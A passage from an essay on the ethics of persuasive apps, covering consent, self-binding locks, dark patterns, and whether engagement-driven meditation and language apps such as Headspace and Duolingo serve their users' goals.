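Jacobs argues that consent still matters for products that users can abandon, unlike an operation, because people can come to depend on them. Someone recovering from severe burnout may use an app that helps her return to work, and stopping could complicate the return. An employee who gives up a device that the employer paid for might have to repay the cost. These products also set out to change people, so a user may no longer agree to what she accepted at the start. Jacobs admits that easy withdrawal may interfere with keeping people at a task they find hard, but she gives voluntariness priority over persistence, unlike the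 focus app, which puts persistence first until noon.

### Voluntary use

"Voluntary" needs a more precise definition, because people do many things willingly without thinking about them. Smids (2012), in *The voluntariness of persuasive technology*, borrows one from bioethics, under which an action is voluntary if and only if it is intentional and substantially free of controlling influences. Someone who walks to the fridge for a beer acts intentionally. If a flatmate blocks their way, that is a controlling influence.

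Smids applies this to the alarm that sounds in a car until the driver fastens the seat belt. Some drivers fasten it only because they cannot bear the noise. They act intentionally, but the noise controls them, so Smids classes the alarm as coercive. If it stopped after a few seconds, it would remind drivers but leave the decision to them. By the same reasoning, a meditation app leaves its user free to ignore it if it sends a single notification at nine in the evening, but not if it sends one every ten minutes until midnight.

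Smids also argues that constant persuasion can wear people down until they give in. He relies on research suggesting that self-control is a limited resource, a finding later researchers have had trouble replicating. But nagging can work without depleting self-control, since people often give in to get some peace.

Acting from habit can still be voluntary. Commuters may catch a train without consciously planning to, yet each step serves their general intention to get to work. Smids applies this to signals at the edge of attention. In an experiment by Jaap Ham and Cees Midden, people set a thermostat while a light on the wall changed colour with their energy use, and they used less energy than people who saw their consumption in figures. If someone wants to save energy and the light works because of that wish, the saving is voluntary. Smids therefore wanted to know whether such a light works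 equally well on people who don't care about saving energy.

The provider of a meditation app could check whether a streak brings people back just as reliably after they have stopped wanting to meditate. If it does, its effect no longer depends on what they intend, and their original consent does little to excuse it.

### Consenting to influence that works without reasons

Being open to argument is one way to govern one's own life, but people also ask for influences that contain no argument. They hire trainers to shout at them and go to films that will make them cry. In *Surveillance based Persuasion*, Ahuja and Kumar argue that people who know their own biases can choose to be persuaded even by "trickery", and that this can increase their autonomy if they endorse both the methods and the results. An app that helps someone stop smoking may use psychological techniques that she could not name.

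Such consent has to cover the techniques as well as the purpose. Ahuja and Kumar use a distinction between *macrosuasion*, the overall aim of a product, and *microsuasion*, the smaller influences built into it. Their example is an app that reminds users of their friends' birthdays and also persuades them to buy a present from a particular website, which pays the app's maker a share. The user agreed to the reminders but not to being persuaded to buy. Likewise, someone who asks an app to help her stop smoking has not thereby agreed to depend on the app.

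It also matters whether people can notice the influence while it is happening. Smids compares the coloured light with subliminal feedback, which appears too briefly for anyone to see consciously. Users can look at a green light and consider whether they still want to save energy. They cannot respond to subliminal messages in this way because, even if they know that a program contains them, they cannot recognise any one of them or tell what it says. Smids allows that subliminal feedback might sometimes be justified, but refuses to call it persuasion.

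People can consent to influence that doesn't work by giving them reasons, but their consent protects them less than it seems to if they cannot check what the influence is doing. A student using a focus app can check its effect by looking at the clock. A user who had agreed in general terms to a chatbot's "emotional engagement features" could not tell whether a particular sad remark was one of them.

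### Ulysses contracts, self-nudges and boosts

In the *Odyssey*, Ulysses wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths. He has his crew tie him to the mast and orders them to ignore him if he begs for release. A *Ulysses contract* is an agreement that authorises other people to override one's later wishes. Some people with bipolar disorder, for example, ask in advance to be treated during an episode even if they refuse treatment at the time. Economists use the broader term *commitment device* for any arrangement by which people make a future option unavailable or less attractive to themselves. A smoker who is quitting might give a friend £50 to keep if the smoker relapses.

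Self-binding removes options and so seems to reduce freedom, but its defenders argue that governing one's own life includes carrying out plans even after one's mood changes. We let people bind themselves with promises and mortgages, so it would be odd to forbid them to lock away a phone for three hours. Ahuja and Kumar accept that an app that locks users out of their phones restricts their freedom, but argue that it increases their autonomy by helping them do what they had decided to do.

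A milder method is *self-nudging*, which the philosopher Samuli Reijula and the psychologist Ralph Hertwig describe in *Self-nudging and the citizen choice architect*. They suggest that people use the techniques of nudging on themselves. A self-nudger might

- set reminders and prompts;
- describe a choice differently, for instance by treating the stairs as a daily decision about health;
- make temptations harder to reach and good options easier; or
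- make a commitment to other people.

Self-nudging avoids several objections to nudges, because the person who designs the nudge knows that it exists and what it is for, and can remove it. There is also some reason to expect people to respond well to arrangements they have made for themselves. Sundar, Bellur and Jia (2012), in *A Theoretical Framework for Designing Preventive Health Applications*, report that customising a diet and exercise programme strengthened people's intention to look after their health if they already cared a good deal about it. However, a user who chooses among settings designs only part of the nudge, because the provider decides which settings exist and which one is the default.

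A *boost* builds a skill, whereas a nudge changes the situation in which someone chooses. Putting the phone in another room is a self-nudge. Learning to notice when one reaches for it out of boredom, and to do something else, is a boost. A boost should still work after the person has deleted the app that taught it, while a nudge usually stops working once it is removed. It is difficult to boost anyone secretly because people have to cooperate by practising the skill. Reijula and Hertwig regard teaching people to nudge themselves as a boost, although each self-nudge is still a nudge.

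Much persuasive design makes actions simpler instead of teaching people new skills. In Fogg's behaviour model, as *Systemic Digital Exploitation and Counteractive Persuasive Technologies* explains it, people act when motivation, ability and a prompt coincide, and designers who follow the model increase "ability" by simplifying the action. Specker Sullivan and Reiner see nothing unethical in a tool that merely helps someone complete a task. They compare Apple's downtime setting to a triathlon coach, who takes the athlete's goal as given and supplies the means. But they think people are more likely to become skilful users of technology with tools that encourage them to reflect on the values behind their habits.

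A boost takes more effort than a lock, and some people would rather have the lock. A student with an exam in three weeks has no obvious reason to spend that time learning to resist videos.

### How hard a lock should be to lift

A lock that the student can lift at once, like the limits built into most phones, fails when the temptation to lift it is strongest. But if nobody can lift the lock, the student is held to an earlier decision even after learning something new. They might need to watch a recorded lecture on the blocked site, or might have decided that the essay can wait.

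Suppose the student tries to open the site 100 times in one term, 90 times from temptation and 10 times for a good reason. The figures below are invented. The harm score adds 1 each time the student gives in to temptation and *k* each time the lock blocks a visit made for a good reason.

| Type of lock | Temptations resisted | Good reasons served in time | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opens at once | 15 of 90 | 10 of 10 | 75 |
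| Opens ten minutes after a request | 70 of 90 | 6 of 10 | 20 + 4*k* |
| Stays shut until noon | 90 of 90 | 0 of 10 | 10*k* |

The delay is better than the strict lock if 20 + 4*k* < 10*k*, or *k* is above about 3.3. It is better than the lock that opens at once if 20 + 4*k* < 75, or *k* is below about 13.8. The strict lock suits a student who rarely needs anything urgently, but not a doctor on call. A delay also has a moral advantage over the strict lock, because the later self can always get its way if it still wants the same thing after ten minutes.

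Delays do not help with changes of mind that last. Derek Parfit imagined a young Russian nobleman who will inherit vast estates. He is a socialist and means to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. He therefore signs a document that will give the land away automatically and that only his wife can revoke, and he makes her promise never to revoke it, even if he asks her to. In middle age he asks her to revoke it. Unlike Ulysses, who will be glad of the ropes once the ship has passed the Sirens, the nobleman may regret his document until he dies. His younger self would have despised his later view, but nothing else about that view resembles a lapse.

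Commitments with expiry dates suit this sort of change. The focus app's lock ends every day at noon, so an earlier decision never binds the student for more than three hours, and the student can then reconsider with nothing tempting on the screen. A person who committed herself to five years of daily meditation, with a fine for each missed day, would be much closer to the nobleman. She could commit herself for a month at a time instead. However, somebody trying to give up gambling may be most at risk on the day the commitment runs out.

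Unlike a timer, a trusted third party can use judgement. A flatmate who holds the passcode can tell whether the student wants access for a lecture or on a whim, and can recognise a real change of mind. But the arrangement gives the flatmate some power over the student, and such power can matter a great deal when the user depends on other people. Jacobs imagines Miriam, an 88-year-old who lives alone and uses the GlowCap pill bottle, which can report missed doses to her family and carers. They might use the reports to decide that she belongs in a nursing home, but because she relies on them, she may feel unable to refuse them access. Users should be able to dismiss such a helper without losing anything else.

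For an ordinary working morning, a temporary lock with a short delay seems the best compromise. A longer or stricter lock needs more evidence that the person will later be glad of it. The strongest evidence is that they have tried such a lock and, after it ended, chosen it again.

### Persuasion that aims to make itself unnecessary

Andreas Spahn's criteria for persuasive technology come from discourse ethics, a theory associated with Jürgen Habermas that says people should settle questions by exchanging reasons as equals. Spahn (2011), in *Moralische Maschinen?*, places persuasion somewhere between convincing people and forcing or manipulating them. He treats a product's signals as messages, which should be comprehensible, true, sincere and appropriate to the situation. One of his examples is a car dashboard that glows green and shows little plants growing when the driver saves fuel. Since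 a dashboard cannot be sincere, Spahn applies that requirement to the people who design or install it.

In a conversation each person can try to persuade the other, but a driver cannot persuade a dashboard. To compensate, Spahn proposes that users should always be able to switch the persuasion off, ignore it, or decide how often and how insistently it occurs. His longer article, *And Lead Us (Not) into Persuasion…?*, adds that persuasion should rest on prior consent, real or hypothetical, and that ideally its goal should be to make further persuasion unnecessary.

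Hypothetical consent is useful when asking every user would be impractical, but any provider can claim that its users would have agreed. The claim deserves little weight unless someone has explained the technique to a sample of users and found that they accept it.

The aim of ending the persuasion is a stricter criterion. It favours boosts over nudges, and reminders that become rarer as a habit forms. A streak does badly by this criterion, because the longer it lasts, the more a user loses by stopping. Yet the criterion seems too demanding for Miriam, whose memory is unlikely to improve and who may need her pill bottle to flash for the rest of her life. A more reasonable requirement would be that a product persuade people no more than they still need.

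*Are persuasive technologies really able to communicate?* objects that discourse ethics fits only a few persuasive strategies, because most of these products give no reasons or arguments and so do not take part in a discourse. This is a fair criticism of treating a blinking light as a speaker. It is a weaker criticism of the requirements that users consent and that the persuasion come to an end, because one could accept these without any theory of communication.

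Unlike a dashboard, a companion chatbot can give reasons and respond to them. Nickel and Spahn's *Trust, Discourse Ethics, and Persuasive Technology* distinguishes one-sided from two-sided communication, and trust in a device from trust in its makers. The chatbot's conversations are two-sided in form, but the user's arguments do not change what the provider rewards in tuning. A user may persuade the chatbot that he needs to go to bed and still hear another sad remark the following night.

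### Dark patterns and the conditions they spoil

A provider can also interfere with the request for consent itself. *Shining a Light on Dark Patterns* (Luguri and Strahilevitz, 2021) defines dark patterns as interfaces whose designers knowingly confuse users, make it difficult for them to express their actual preferences, or manipulate them into certain actions. Researchers have classified these designs in many ways. One survey, mentioned in *Dark patterns in online shopping*, found almost 2,000 instances and sorted them into seven categories. Four common types show how design can undermine different conditions of consent.

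| Type | What the designer does | Example | Condition mainly affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obstruction | Makes one choice slower or harder than another | Several screens between a subscriber and cancellation | Power to withdraw |
| Nagging | Repeats a request after a refusal | A daily prompt to switch on notifications | Voluntariness |
| Concealed terms | Hides or delays facts that matter | A fee that first appears at the checkout | Information and scope |
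| Shaming | Words the refusal so that people dislike choosing it | "No thanks, I'd love to stay penniless" | Voluntariness |

The shaming message comes from Consumer NZ's *Online dark designs have cost New Zealanders millions*, which also reports that three out of four people had come across hidden fees at a checkout. Some dark patterns combine several types. For example, a meditation app could hide its "cancel" link, then ask a user who found it whether she was sure she wanted to give up on her peace of mind.

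Luguri and Strahilevitz tested such designs on American adults by offering them a data protection and identity theft plan. Participants believed that their own money was at stake, though the researchers took no payment and explained the deception afterwards. One group could simply accept or decline. Another saw a mild set of dark patterns, and a third saw an aggressive set that made people who tried to decline sit through further screens. Strahilevitz gave these results in a presentation to the California Privacy Protection Agency (2022):

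| Design | Accepted the plan | Accepted, counting people who dropped out as refusing |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 11% | 11% |
| Mild dark patterns | 26% | 25% |
| Aggressive dark patterns | 42% | 37% |

Because the researchers assigned people to the designs at random, about 11% of each group would have accepted a plain offer. So at least 31 of every 42 people who accepted under the aggressive design, or roughly three-quarters, would have declined a plain offer. Under the mild design, at least 15 of every 26 would have declined. A company that cited such sign-up figures as evidence of consent would mostly be counting people who accepted because of the design.

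The aggressive design annoyed people, while the mild one produced no comparable backlash, so a company that cares about its reputation has reason to prefer the mild version. Less educated participants were more susceptible to the mild design. In a further experiment, concealed information, trick questions and obstruction worked especially well. Luguri and Strahilevitz suspect that dark patterns have spread because companies' own experiments show that they are profitable. If so, this is another case of automated testing favouring a method for its results, whether or not anybody at the company would defend it openly.

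University of Chicago Law School's *Dark Patterns* describes a newer experiment by Strahilevitz, Matthew Kugler and two colleagues on whether people can protect themselves by paying attention. More than 1,700 people signed up for what looked like a video streaming service, with real film titles and artwork, and made six privacy decisions as they did so. The researchers told half of them to choose the most private option every time. Some participants then met repeated prompts, less visible information, unfavourable defaults or extra clicks. These dark patterns led people to give up more privacy, even when they had been told to protect it. This is a stronger result than showing that design influences inattentive people, because these participants had a clear goal.

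The design of a cookie banner sometimes has little effect on whether people agree. *Dark and Bright Patterns in Cookie Consent Requests* (2025) reports an experiment on news websites in which people agreed in 93.8% of cases and only 4.0% of participants changed their behaviour between designs. When nearly everyone agrees anyway, a dark pattern has little room to increase agreement. The figures do little to show that the consent was sound, since people who always click "agree" may not be deciding anything. Experiments by Midas Nouwens and colleagues, summarised in *Dark patterns in online shopping*, found that removing the "reject all" button from the first screen raised the rate of consent, but that it made no difference whether the request blocked the page.

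### Leaving as easily as joining

A reviewer can rarely run a randomised experiment on a company's sign-up screen, but anyone with a stopwatch can compare joining with leaving. The Regulatory Review's *Regulating Dark Patterns* describes support among legal scholars for the principle that cancelling should be as easy as subscribing. One could put this as a ratio:

exit ratio = time a typical user needs to leave ÷ time a typical user needs to join

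If subscribing to the meditation app takes 90 seconds and cancelling takes six minutes, the ratio of cancelling time to subscribing time is 4. Time is a better measure than clicks because finding and clicking one hidden link may take longer than clicking five obvious ones. Consumer NZ asked people to cancel a HelloFresh meal-kit subscription and found that the five-step process took several minutes. Comparing the two times requires no theory of manipulation or knowledge of the company's intentions. It also uses the company's own sign-up process as the standard, so the company can't easily claim that it was unable to make cancelling quick.

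Providers may have their own reasons to avoid designs that obstruct choice. Deceptive Patterns, a website that collects research on such designs, summarises a study of cancellation in which dark patterns reduced users' trust by 28%. But the study surveyed people about situations described to them, and people who say they have lost trust may still be paying.

A company can improve its ratio by making it slower to join, which helps nobody. Some delay in leaving is also worthwhile, such as a warning that closing an account will delete ten years of photographs. A more basic problem is that the ratio measures only the procedure for joining and leaving. The short-video feed takes less time to delete than to install, and one swipe closes it for the night. It therefore passes easily, even though the viewer finds it hard to stop and a student may stay only because her friends do. The chatbot would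 pass too, even if its user felt that deleting it was like abandoning someone.

The provider also decides what a user must do to leave. *Dark Patterns in the Opt-Out Process* (Tran, Mehrotra and colleagues, 2024) points out that businesses covered by California's privacy law can still obstruct people who want to stop the sale of their data, because the businesses run the opt-out process. Any measure of how long it takes to leave should start when the user decides to leave, since measuring only the final "cancel" button would miss any earlier obstacles.

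The focus app fails the test if we apply it to the lock itself, because the student sets the lock in seconds and then cannot lift it for three hours. According to The Regulatory Review, Johanna Gunawan and her colleagues argue that dark patterns are wrong because they are a form of self-dealing. By that standard the lock is not a dark pattern, since the student asked for it and the provider gains nothing from it at ten in the morning. The test should therefore apply to the student's arrangement with the provider, not to the lock. If the student cancels at ten, the provider should stop charging immediately, but the lock can still run until noon.

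## Whose benefit: self-improvement apps that live on engagement

If dark patterns are wrong because they are a form of self-dealing, the same idea might apply to influence in general. Influence would be legitimate if it served the user, and illegitimate if it served the provider or an advertiser at the user's expense. By this criterion the focus app's lock is legitimate, and autoplay at midnight probably isn't. The meditation app is harder to judge, because its nine o'clock reminder helps the user meditate and helps the provider keep a subscriber.

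The philosopher Marijn Sax developed an account of manipulation for commercial health apps such as Headspace. He imagines a data scientist who understands Headspace's methods and might still buy what it offers her.

### How health apps earn money

Sax lists five ways the provider of an app can make money. It can charge a one-off price, charge a subscription, sell advertising space, sell extras inside the app, or profit from users' data. In Sax's view, all five give the provider an incentive to have as many active users as possible, because each user might buy something, see an advertisement or supply data. Apple tells developers that "the path to monetization is through engagement". Google offers them software that records 500 kinds of event inside an app and lets them change its appearance for a particular audience. A company with such tools can experiment continuously to find out what brings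 people back and what turns them into paying customers (called "conversion" in the industry).

However, providers gain more from extra use under some of the five models than under others. An app funded by advertising earns more from every extra minute. A subscription brings in the same amount from someone who meditates every day as from someone who has forgotten she is paying, and gyms can profit from members who never come. After a one-off sale, further use brings in no more money, though it may lead to a good review. Active users are probably more likely to renew, so Sax is right that most providers want them, but how much a provider wants them depends on the model.

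### Sax's four conditions

On Sax's account, an influence on someone's decisions is manipulative if it meets all of these conditions:

- The manipulator intends it.
- It serves the manipulator's ends by making use of the person, whose true interests the manipulator either disregards or serves only as a means.
- It targets characteristics of the person that the manipulator can exploit, and that the manipulator knows about, presumes or infers.
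- The manipulator never announces or emphasises it, though it may still work if the person finds out.

The second condition allows a manipulator to take good care of someone, as a farmer takes care of a pig. Sax says such a manipulator "encapsulates" the other person's interests, looking after them for strategic reasons.

Exploitable characteristics include needs that everyone has, such as the need for love or health, and Sax argues that health apps also create new ones. Fitbit told customers that fitness was "not just about gym time". MyFitnessPal filled about 80% of its home screen with a blog that presented playlists, headphones and alarm clocks as relevant to health. People who come to believe that everything they do affects their health have more worries that a company can appeal to. Some of the blog's posts were also disguised advertisements, which is relevant to the fourth condition.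 For example, a post about a day in the life of a yoga teacher promoted skincare products.

### The Headspace case

Sax chose Headspace as a test case because it looks innocent. The app has soft colours and little text, and seems to offer only meditation exercises. After a few free sessions, users can subscribe or buy more sessions, including packs on coping with cravings or cancer.

Since companies like Headspace keep their methods secret, Sax read their job advertisements. In October 2018 Headspace wanted a senior data analyst to "identify key levers for new user growth, retention, and revenue". It also wanted a head of growth with a bias towards experimentation. Sax admits that the advertisements suggest but do not prove that Headspace optimises for engagement and conversion, because the people it hired may have done work other than what was advertised.

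They also don't show why the company wanted to keep its users. A clinic that cared only about its patients would still want to know why some of them stopped coming. Sax's case therefore depends on a further claim, that such apps pursue engagement indiscriminately, whether or not the app is helping the user. Sax argues that if a provider does this, any improvement in people's health is a by-product. Maximum use of a calorie counter, for example, could seriously harm someone with an eating disorder. This is a good argument about what indiscriminate optimisation would mean, but job advertisements can't show that Headspace was doing it.

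Sax concludes that the conditions for empowering users largely overlap with those for manipulating them. Suppose the meditation app's records show that one user is most anxious on Sunday nights. The provider could offer her a breathing exercise then, or a more expensive subscription when she is least able to think clearly about it. Both require the same data and the same ability to personalise the app, so Sax recommends looking at how a provider uses them.

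### Profit and good intentions

A driving instructor teaches for money, and may care whether a pupil passes only because passes help the school's reputation, but the pupil has no complaint if the lessons are good. Sax accepts that nearly all trade meets the first two conditions, so profit alone cannot make an app manipulative. The third and fourth conditions must therefore separate manipulation from ordinary selling, which they don't do cleanly. Sax grants that one could stretch all four to cover a billboard, but argues that a billboard deserves less scrutiny because it shows everyone the same message in one place, while an app can collect information about each user and send a notification at any hour.

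In *Between Empowerment and Manipulation*, a dissertation on the same apps, Sax (2021) adds that we should focus on the relationship that develops over time rather than on separate interactions. Returning users "store value" in an app. A 200-day streak and two years of mood notes are hard to move to another app, so a user may put up with treatment that would have made her leave in the first week.

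Another advantage of the driving school is that its pupils know what they want, and an examiner tells them when they have achieved it. The meditation app's user finds it harder to judge whether she is calmer than she was a year ago, and harder still to judge whether the app is the reason. So a provider could serve her badly for a long time before its reputation suffered.

Well-meant manipulation raises the opposite problem. Sax's account requires manipulators to serve themselves, so it excludes a parent who tricks a daughter into staying at home to do her homework, and Irving, who kept Tonya from going back to an abusive partner. Sax considers this a strength of the account because so-called manipulation of loved ones is not a moral wrong. But one of the examples is a person who manipulates a partner into having sex, and the partner could surely object to that even if the motive was affectionate.

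Software can also steer people for their own good without their knowledge. Kühler (2021), in *Exploring the phenomenon and ethical issues of AI paternalism in health apps*, describes an app that analyses a user's health and leaves certain foods out of its meal suggestions without telling the user. Kühler argues that a user's general consent to the app doesn't necessarily cover every such influence, especially one the user doesn't know about. You might let a friend advise you whenever he liked and still be annoyed to learn that he had hidden an option from you because he thought it would do you no good.

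So asking who benefits cannot settle whether the methods are acceptable. If a charity ran the meditation app and falsely told users that one missed day undid their progress, it would be deceiving them even though nobody profited. Asking who benefits is more useful for finding out whether a provider treats its users' interests as an aim or only as a means. That requires cases where those interests conflict with the provider's own.

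### When the goal and the metric diverge

When the same action serves both the user's goal and the provider's metric, a provider that cares about its users behaves just like one that cares only about renewals. A *test of divergence* therefore checks what the product does when the goal and the metric call for different actions.

Suppose the provider of the meditation app tries two reminder policies on 1,000 new users each. Under policy A, reminders become rarer once a user practises regularly. Under policy B, reminders continue every day and mention the user's streak. A year later, the provider asks whether users have reached the goal they set when they joined. The figures are invented.

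| | Reached their goal | Still subscribe |
|---|---|---|
| Policy A | 60% | 20% |
| Policy B | 40% | 35% |

Policy B keeps 150 more subscribers, but 200 fewer people reach their goal. If another year costs £60, policy B brings in an extra £9,000, or £45 for each additional person who misses their goal. A provider that sees both columns and chooses policy B for the money serves its users' interests only as a means of earning it. A provider that records only renewals would also choose policy B, and would never learn that fewer people had reached their goal. This is the kind of carelessness Klenk describes, since the provider could have asked users whether they had reached it.

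The provider cannot reasonably be expected to put users first whatever the cost. If renewals of 20% did not cover its expenses, policy A would help 600 people this year and nobody after that. The test is whether the provider gives users' goals any weight of their own when they conflict with income. A company that could easily afford to lose the £9,000 and still chooses policy B gives those goals very little weight.

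The result also depends on measuring goals well. Someone who has paid for a year may say she is calmer to avoid feeling foolish. Others may have joined to sleep better and stayed because they enjoy the sessions, and the provider has not failed them by keeping them. If the app has changed what a user values, through value capture, she may sincerely report a success she would not have recognised as one when she joined.

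Outsiders can apply a rougher version of the test without an experiment by looking at features where the user's and the provider's interests conflict. One example is whether the meditation app lets a user record a session she did with her phone switched off, which would make her record more accurate but give the provider one less visit. Another is whether the provider offers to stop charging someone who has not opened the app for two months. She counts as a failure if the provider measures daily use but as a success if it measures revenue, so its choice may also show which metric it really follows.

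The short-video feed is harder to test because few of its users have a definite goal. But a viewer who sets an eleven o'clock limit does have one, and the feed fails the test if the provider makes that limit easier to dismiss in order to increase viewing time.

### Streaks and streak repair

The seven studies in *On or Off Track* (Silverman and Barasch, 2022) found that people were more likely to repeat an activity when a log showed an unbroken streak than when it showed a broken one. The effect depended on how the log presented their behaviour, not on what they had done. Silverman and Barasch explain that people treat keeping up a logged streak as a goal in itself. Two users who have meditated equally often might therefore differ in whether they meditate again because of how an app's designers chose to display their logs.

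The two researchers also found 101 cases of apps using streaks, including Snapchat, Candy Crush Saga and the language-learning app Duolingo, according to Medical Xpress (2023). University of Colorado Boulder (2023) quotes Barasch calling streaks a "win-win", because people who log their activities usually want to accomplish something and the company earns money when they come back. That is fair as long as keeping the streak helps them accomplish it. It doesn't help someone with a fever who gets up to do a lesson she won't remember.

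The interests of users and providers can also diverge after a missed day. Participants in *Investigating the Role of Situational Disruptors in Engagement* (2025), a study of digital mental health tools, said that losing a streak demotivated them. One said she thought that after a few missed days she "might as well just like give up the whole thing". If people react like this, a strict streak is bad for the provider as well, so the provider has a selfish reason to make it more lenient. One participant suggested letting users mark busy days in advance, so the tool would ask for a number or an emoji on those days instead of a full diary entry.

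Many apps let people repair a broken streak. Silverman and Barasch found that a break discouraged people less when they could repair it. *How to check in continually over 4,000 days* (2026), which draws on a long-term learner's experience, argues that making up a missed day helps people persevere. It compares the gap to a broken window that invites further damage. A learner who has kept going for more than ten years is not typical, but the advice is consistent with Silverman and Barasch's experiments.

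Letting users repair a broken streak for free easily passes the test of divergence, because the learner goes back to learning and the provider keeps a user. Charging for repair changes the provider's incentives. Desirability Lab, a design blog, reports that Duolingo sells "streak freezes", which protect a streak when the user misses a day, for the app's own currency. Users of such apps can often earn the currency, so not everyone who buys a freeze spends money. When a provider charges real money for repair, it profits from a loss it designed and would lose income if it made the reset gentler. One could ask such a provider whether it would keep the reset if repairs had to be free.

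Rewards may also weaken the motive they are meant to support. *The ABC of digital health* (Grüning, Beermann and colleagues, 2026) cites a large body of experiments showing that streaks, points and competition raise use in the short run but can crowd out the interest in the activity that would have kept people going without the app. It advises designers to let such features fade as the behaviour becomes self-sustaining. Policy A does this with reminders, and Headspace could reasonably be asked to do the same with its "run-streak", which the paper describes as resetting to zero after one missed day.

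However, Grüning and colleagues also suggest judging an app partly by how many people still use it after 30, 60 and 90 days. A team that followed both pieces of advice could see its figures fall because the fading had worked. Their preferred example, one sec, partly avoids this problem because it interrupts other apps automatically and can help people who haven't opened it for weeks. (Grüning has research projects in collaboration with one sec.)

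Some products with no goal beyond the conversation offer similar rewards. *Playing Games with My Heart* (2026) found that the companion apps Replika, Linky and Paradot gave users in-app currency for their first visit each day.

### Retention at Duolingo

Duolingo is better documented than Headspace because it is a public company and tells investors what it measures. According to CX Dive (2026), the retention figure it watches most is the share of each day's users who return the next day. Pulse 2.0's *Duolingo* (2026) puts retention at a record 84%, and the chief executive, Luis von Ahn, said the next-day figure had risen by about one percentage point in a year. If every user had the same chance *q* of returning each day, the average run of consecutive days would be 1/(1 − *q*), the same formula that gave the number of items in a feed session. An increase from 83% to 84% would then lengthen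 the average run by about 6%, from 5.9 days to 6.25.

The streak is one of the company's main ways of raising this figure. In Lenny's Newsletter's *Behind the product*, Jackson Shuttleworth, who leads Duolingo's retention team, discusses more than 600 experiments on it. Changing a button's text from "continue" to "commit to my goal" significantly increased retention. The team also stopped basing the streak on points, which had confused people, and now requires only one lesson a day. This rule is easier to follow, but a tired learner can satisfy it with a lesson that teaches her very little. Shuttleworth says a streak cannot make up for a weak product, so the team doesn't see it as a substitute for teaching.

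24/7 Wall St.'s *Duolingo Q3 2026* (2026) reports that Duolingo set aside $11.4 million towards a company-wide bonus that depends on growth in daily users. This is firmer evidence of the company's goals than a job advertisement, because it shows what the company pays staff to achieve.

Duolingo has also given up some revenue for its users. Von Ahn said that the company had made some of its money by "adding friction to the free use of product", and it is now removing some of that friction. In a letter on its investor site, Duolingo blames slower growth partly on its earlier focus on making money, and says it will now prioritise better teaching and user growth. *Duolingo's soft quarterly revenue outlook overshadows stronger user growth forecast* (Sriram, 2026) reports that the company forecast lower revenue than Wall Street expected while putting engagement ahead of near-term income.

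But revenue and engagement are both the provider's metrics, and von Ahn expects more daily users to bring in more revenue eventually. The sacrifice therefore doesn't show what Duolingo would do if engagement conflicted with learning. We would have good evidence that the company cares about learning for its own sake if it adopted a new kind of lesson that left people speaking better Spanish but opening the app on fewer days.

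### Products that people should outgrow

Any product that loses customers when it succeeds has a conflict of this kind. A dating app loses two customers when it makes a good match, and people who use an app to give up smoking should eventually no longer need it. Alberts argues in *Designing to Minimise Rather than Maximise Dependence on Behaviour Change Technologies* that many self-improvement tools work only while people use them, so those who abandon the tool often abandon the new behaviour too. She would prefer tools that teach lasting skills, such as a language app that gradually sends learners to films, books and groups of speakers. On this view, people may use a tool less because it has worked, and steady use may be a sign of dependence.

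Some researchers share companies' preference for keeping people in the app. In an earlier review, Alberts and two colleagues examined 15 research papers that applied self-determination theory, a psychological account of motivation, to behaviour change. Eleven focused on making the app enjoyable to use rather than helping people value the behaviour itself. However, Alberts's position paper reports no trial in which a tool designed to make itself unnecessary did better than an ordinary one.

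Usage figures can't show how often people leave because they have succeeded. *Objective User Engagement With Mental Health Apps* (Baumel, Muench and colleagues, 2019) examined 93 popular apps and found that, for the median app, only 3.3% of new users opened it on the thirtieth day. The median was 4.7% for meditation apps and zero for breathing exercise apps. *Operationalizing Engagement With an Interpretation Bias Smartphone App Intervention* lists possible reasons why people stop using such apps, including that they have "gotten what they need" and that the novelty has worn off. Someone can learn a breathing exercise in an afternoon, so some users may have left satisfied, though it would be optimistic to assume that most did.

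More use does not clearly mean more benefit. *A Personalized, Transdiagnostic Smartphone Intervention (Mello) Targeting Repetitive Negative Thinking* found no significant association between how much young people with depression and anxiety used the Mello app and how much their symptoms changed, but with only 29 users, the trial could easily have missed one. To learn whether people left because they were better, a provider would have to contact them after they left, and it has little commercial reason to do so except to win them back.

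### Would the maker use it?

Nir Eyal's 2014 book *Hooked*, which teaches companies to build habit-forming products, includes a "manipulation matrix" for designers who worry about what they are making. Its two questions are whether the maker would use the product and whether the product materially improves users' lives.

| | Improves users' lives | Does not improve them |
|---|---|---|
| Maker would use it | Facilitator | Entertainer |
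| Maker would not use it | Peddler | Dealer |

Eyal encourages designers to be facilitators. The matrix takes a minute to apply and needs no data, so a team can use it before writing any code. It should also make someone who designs slot machines but would never play one hesitate.

Both questions have weaknesses. On the first, a thirty-year-old with a good memory has no use for a pill bottle that flashes, but that is no reason for her to doubt its value to an 88-year-old. Makers may also happily use a feed because they don't share their users' difficulty in stopping, a problem that the golden rule for designers has too. The second question relies on makers to judge their own products, and an app that improves most users' lives may still harm the few who have an eating disorder.

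The matrix also applies to a product as a whole. The makers of the meditation app probably meditate and can truthfully say that it helps people, so they are facilitators under either policy A or policy B. Yet whether 200 people reach their goals depends on which policy the makers choose. A team that runs hundreds of experiments would have to ask Eyal's second question about each new version, and would need evidence about users' lives to answer it.

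### Changing what the provider is paid for

If the trouble is that providers earn money from use and not from success, one remedy is to pay them for success. Suppose the meditation app's users agreed to pay a fee on reaching their goal, in addition to the £60 for anyone who subscribes for another year. For every 1,000 users, the provider would then earn:

| Fee for reaching the goal | Policy A | Policy B |
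|---|---|---|
| None | £12,000 | £21,000 |
| £45 | £39,000 | £39,000 |
| £60 | £48,000 | £45,000 |

Policy A becomes more profitable for the provider at any fee above £45. The calculation assumes that the fee does not change what people do or say, but users could save money by denying that they felt calmer, and the provider could encourage them to set easy goals or recruit people who were likely to succeed anyway. Paying by outcome would suit an app for giving up smoking better than one that promises calm, because a breath test can check the result.

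Alberts suggests subscriptions with an explicit "graduation" phase, or intensive support that gives way to a few resources people can return to. A provider could also sell a three-month course at a fixed price, and would gain nothing by prolonging it. But it would have less reason to help once it had been paid, so like the driving school, it would need customers who could judge the result and tell others.

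Sax proposes something like a duty of care. A company that collects a lot of data about its users would have a responsibility not to target their health-related weaknesses for commercial gain, and could use its profiles to decide whom to leave alone. If the meditation app's provider saw that a user always opened the app at two minutes to midnight and closed it as soon as the streak counter changed, it might stop sending her streak warnings.

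A duty of loyalty, like the one trustees owe to the people whose money they manage, would go further by forbidding providers to put their own interests ahead of their users' when the two conflict. A provider could not choose policy B for the sake of renewals. But a provider that had never asked users about their goals could claim it knew of no conflict, so the duty would also have to require providers to find out what their users wanted and whether they got it.

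## How the law draws the line

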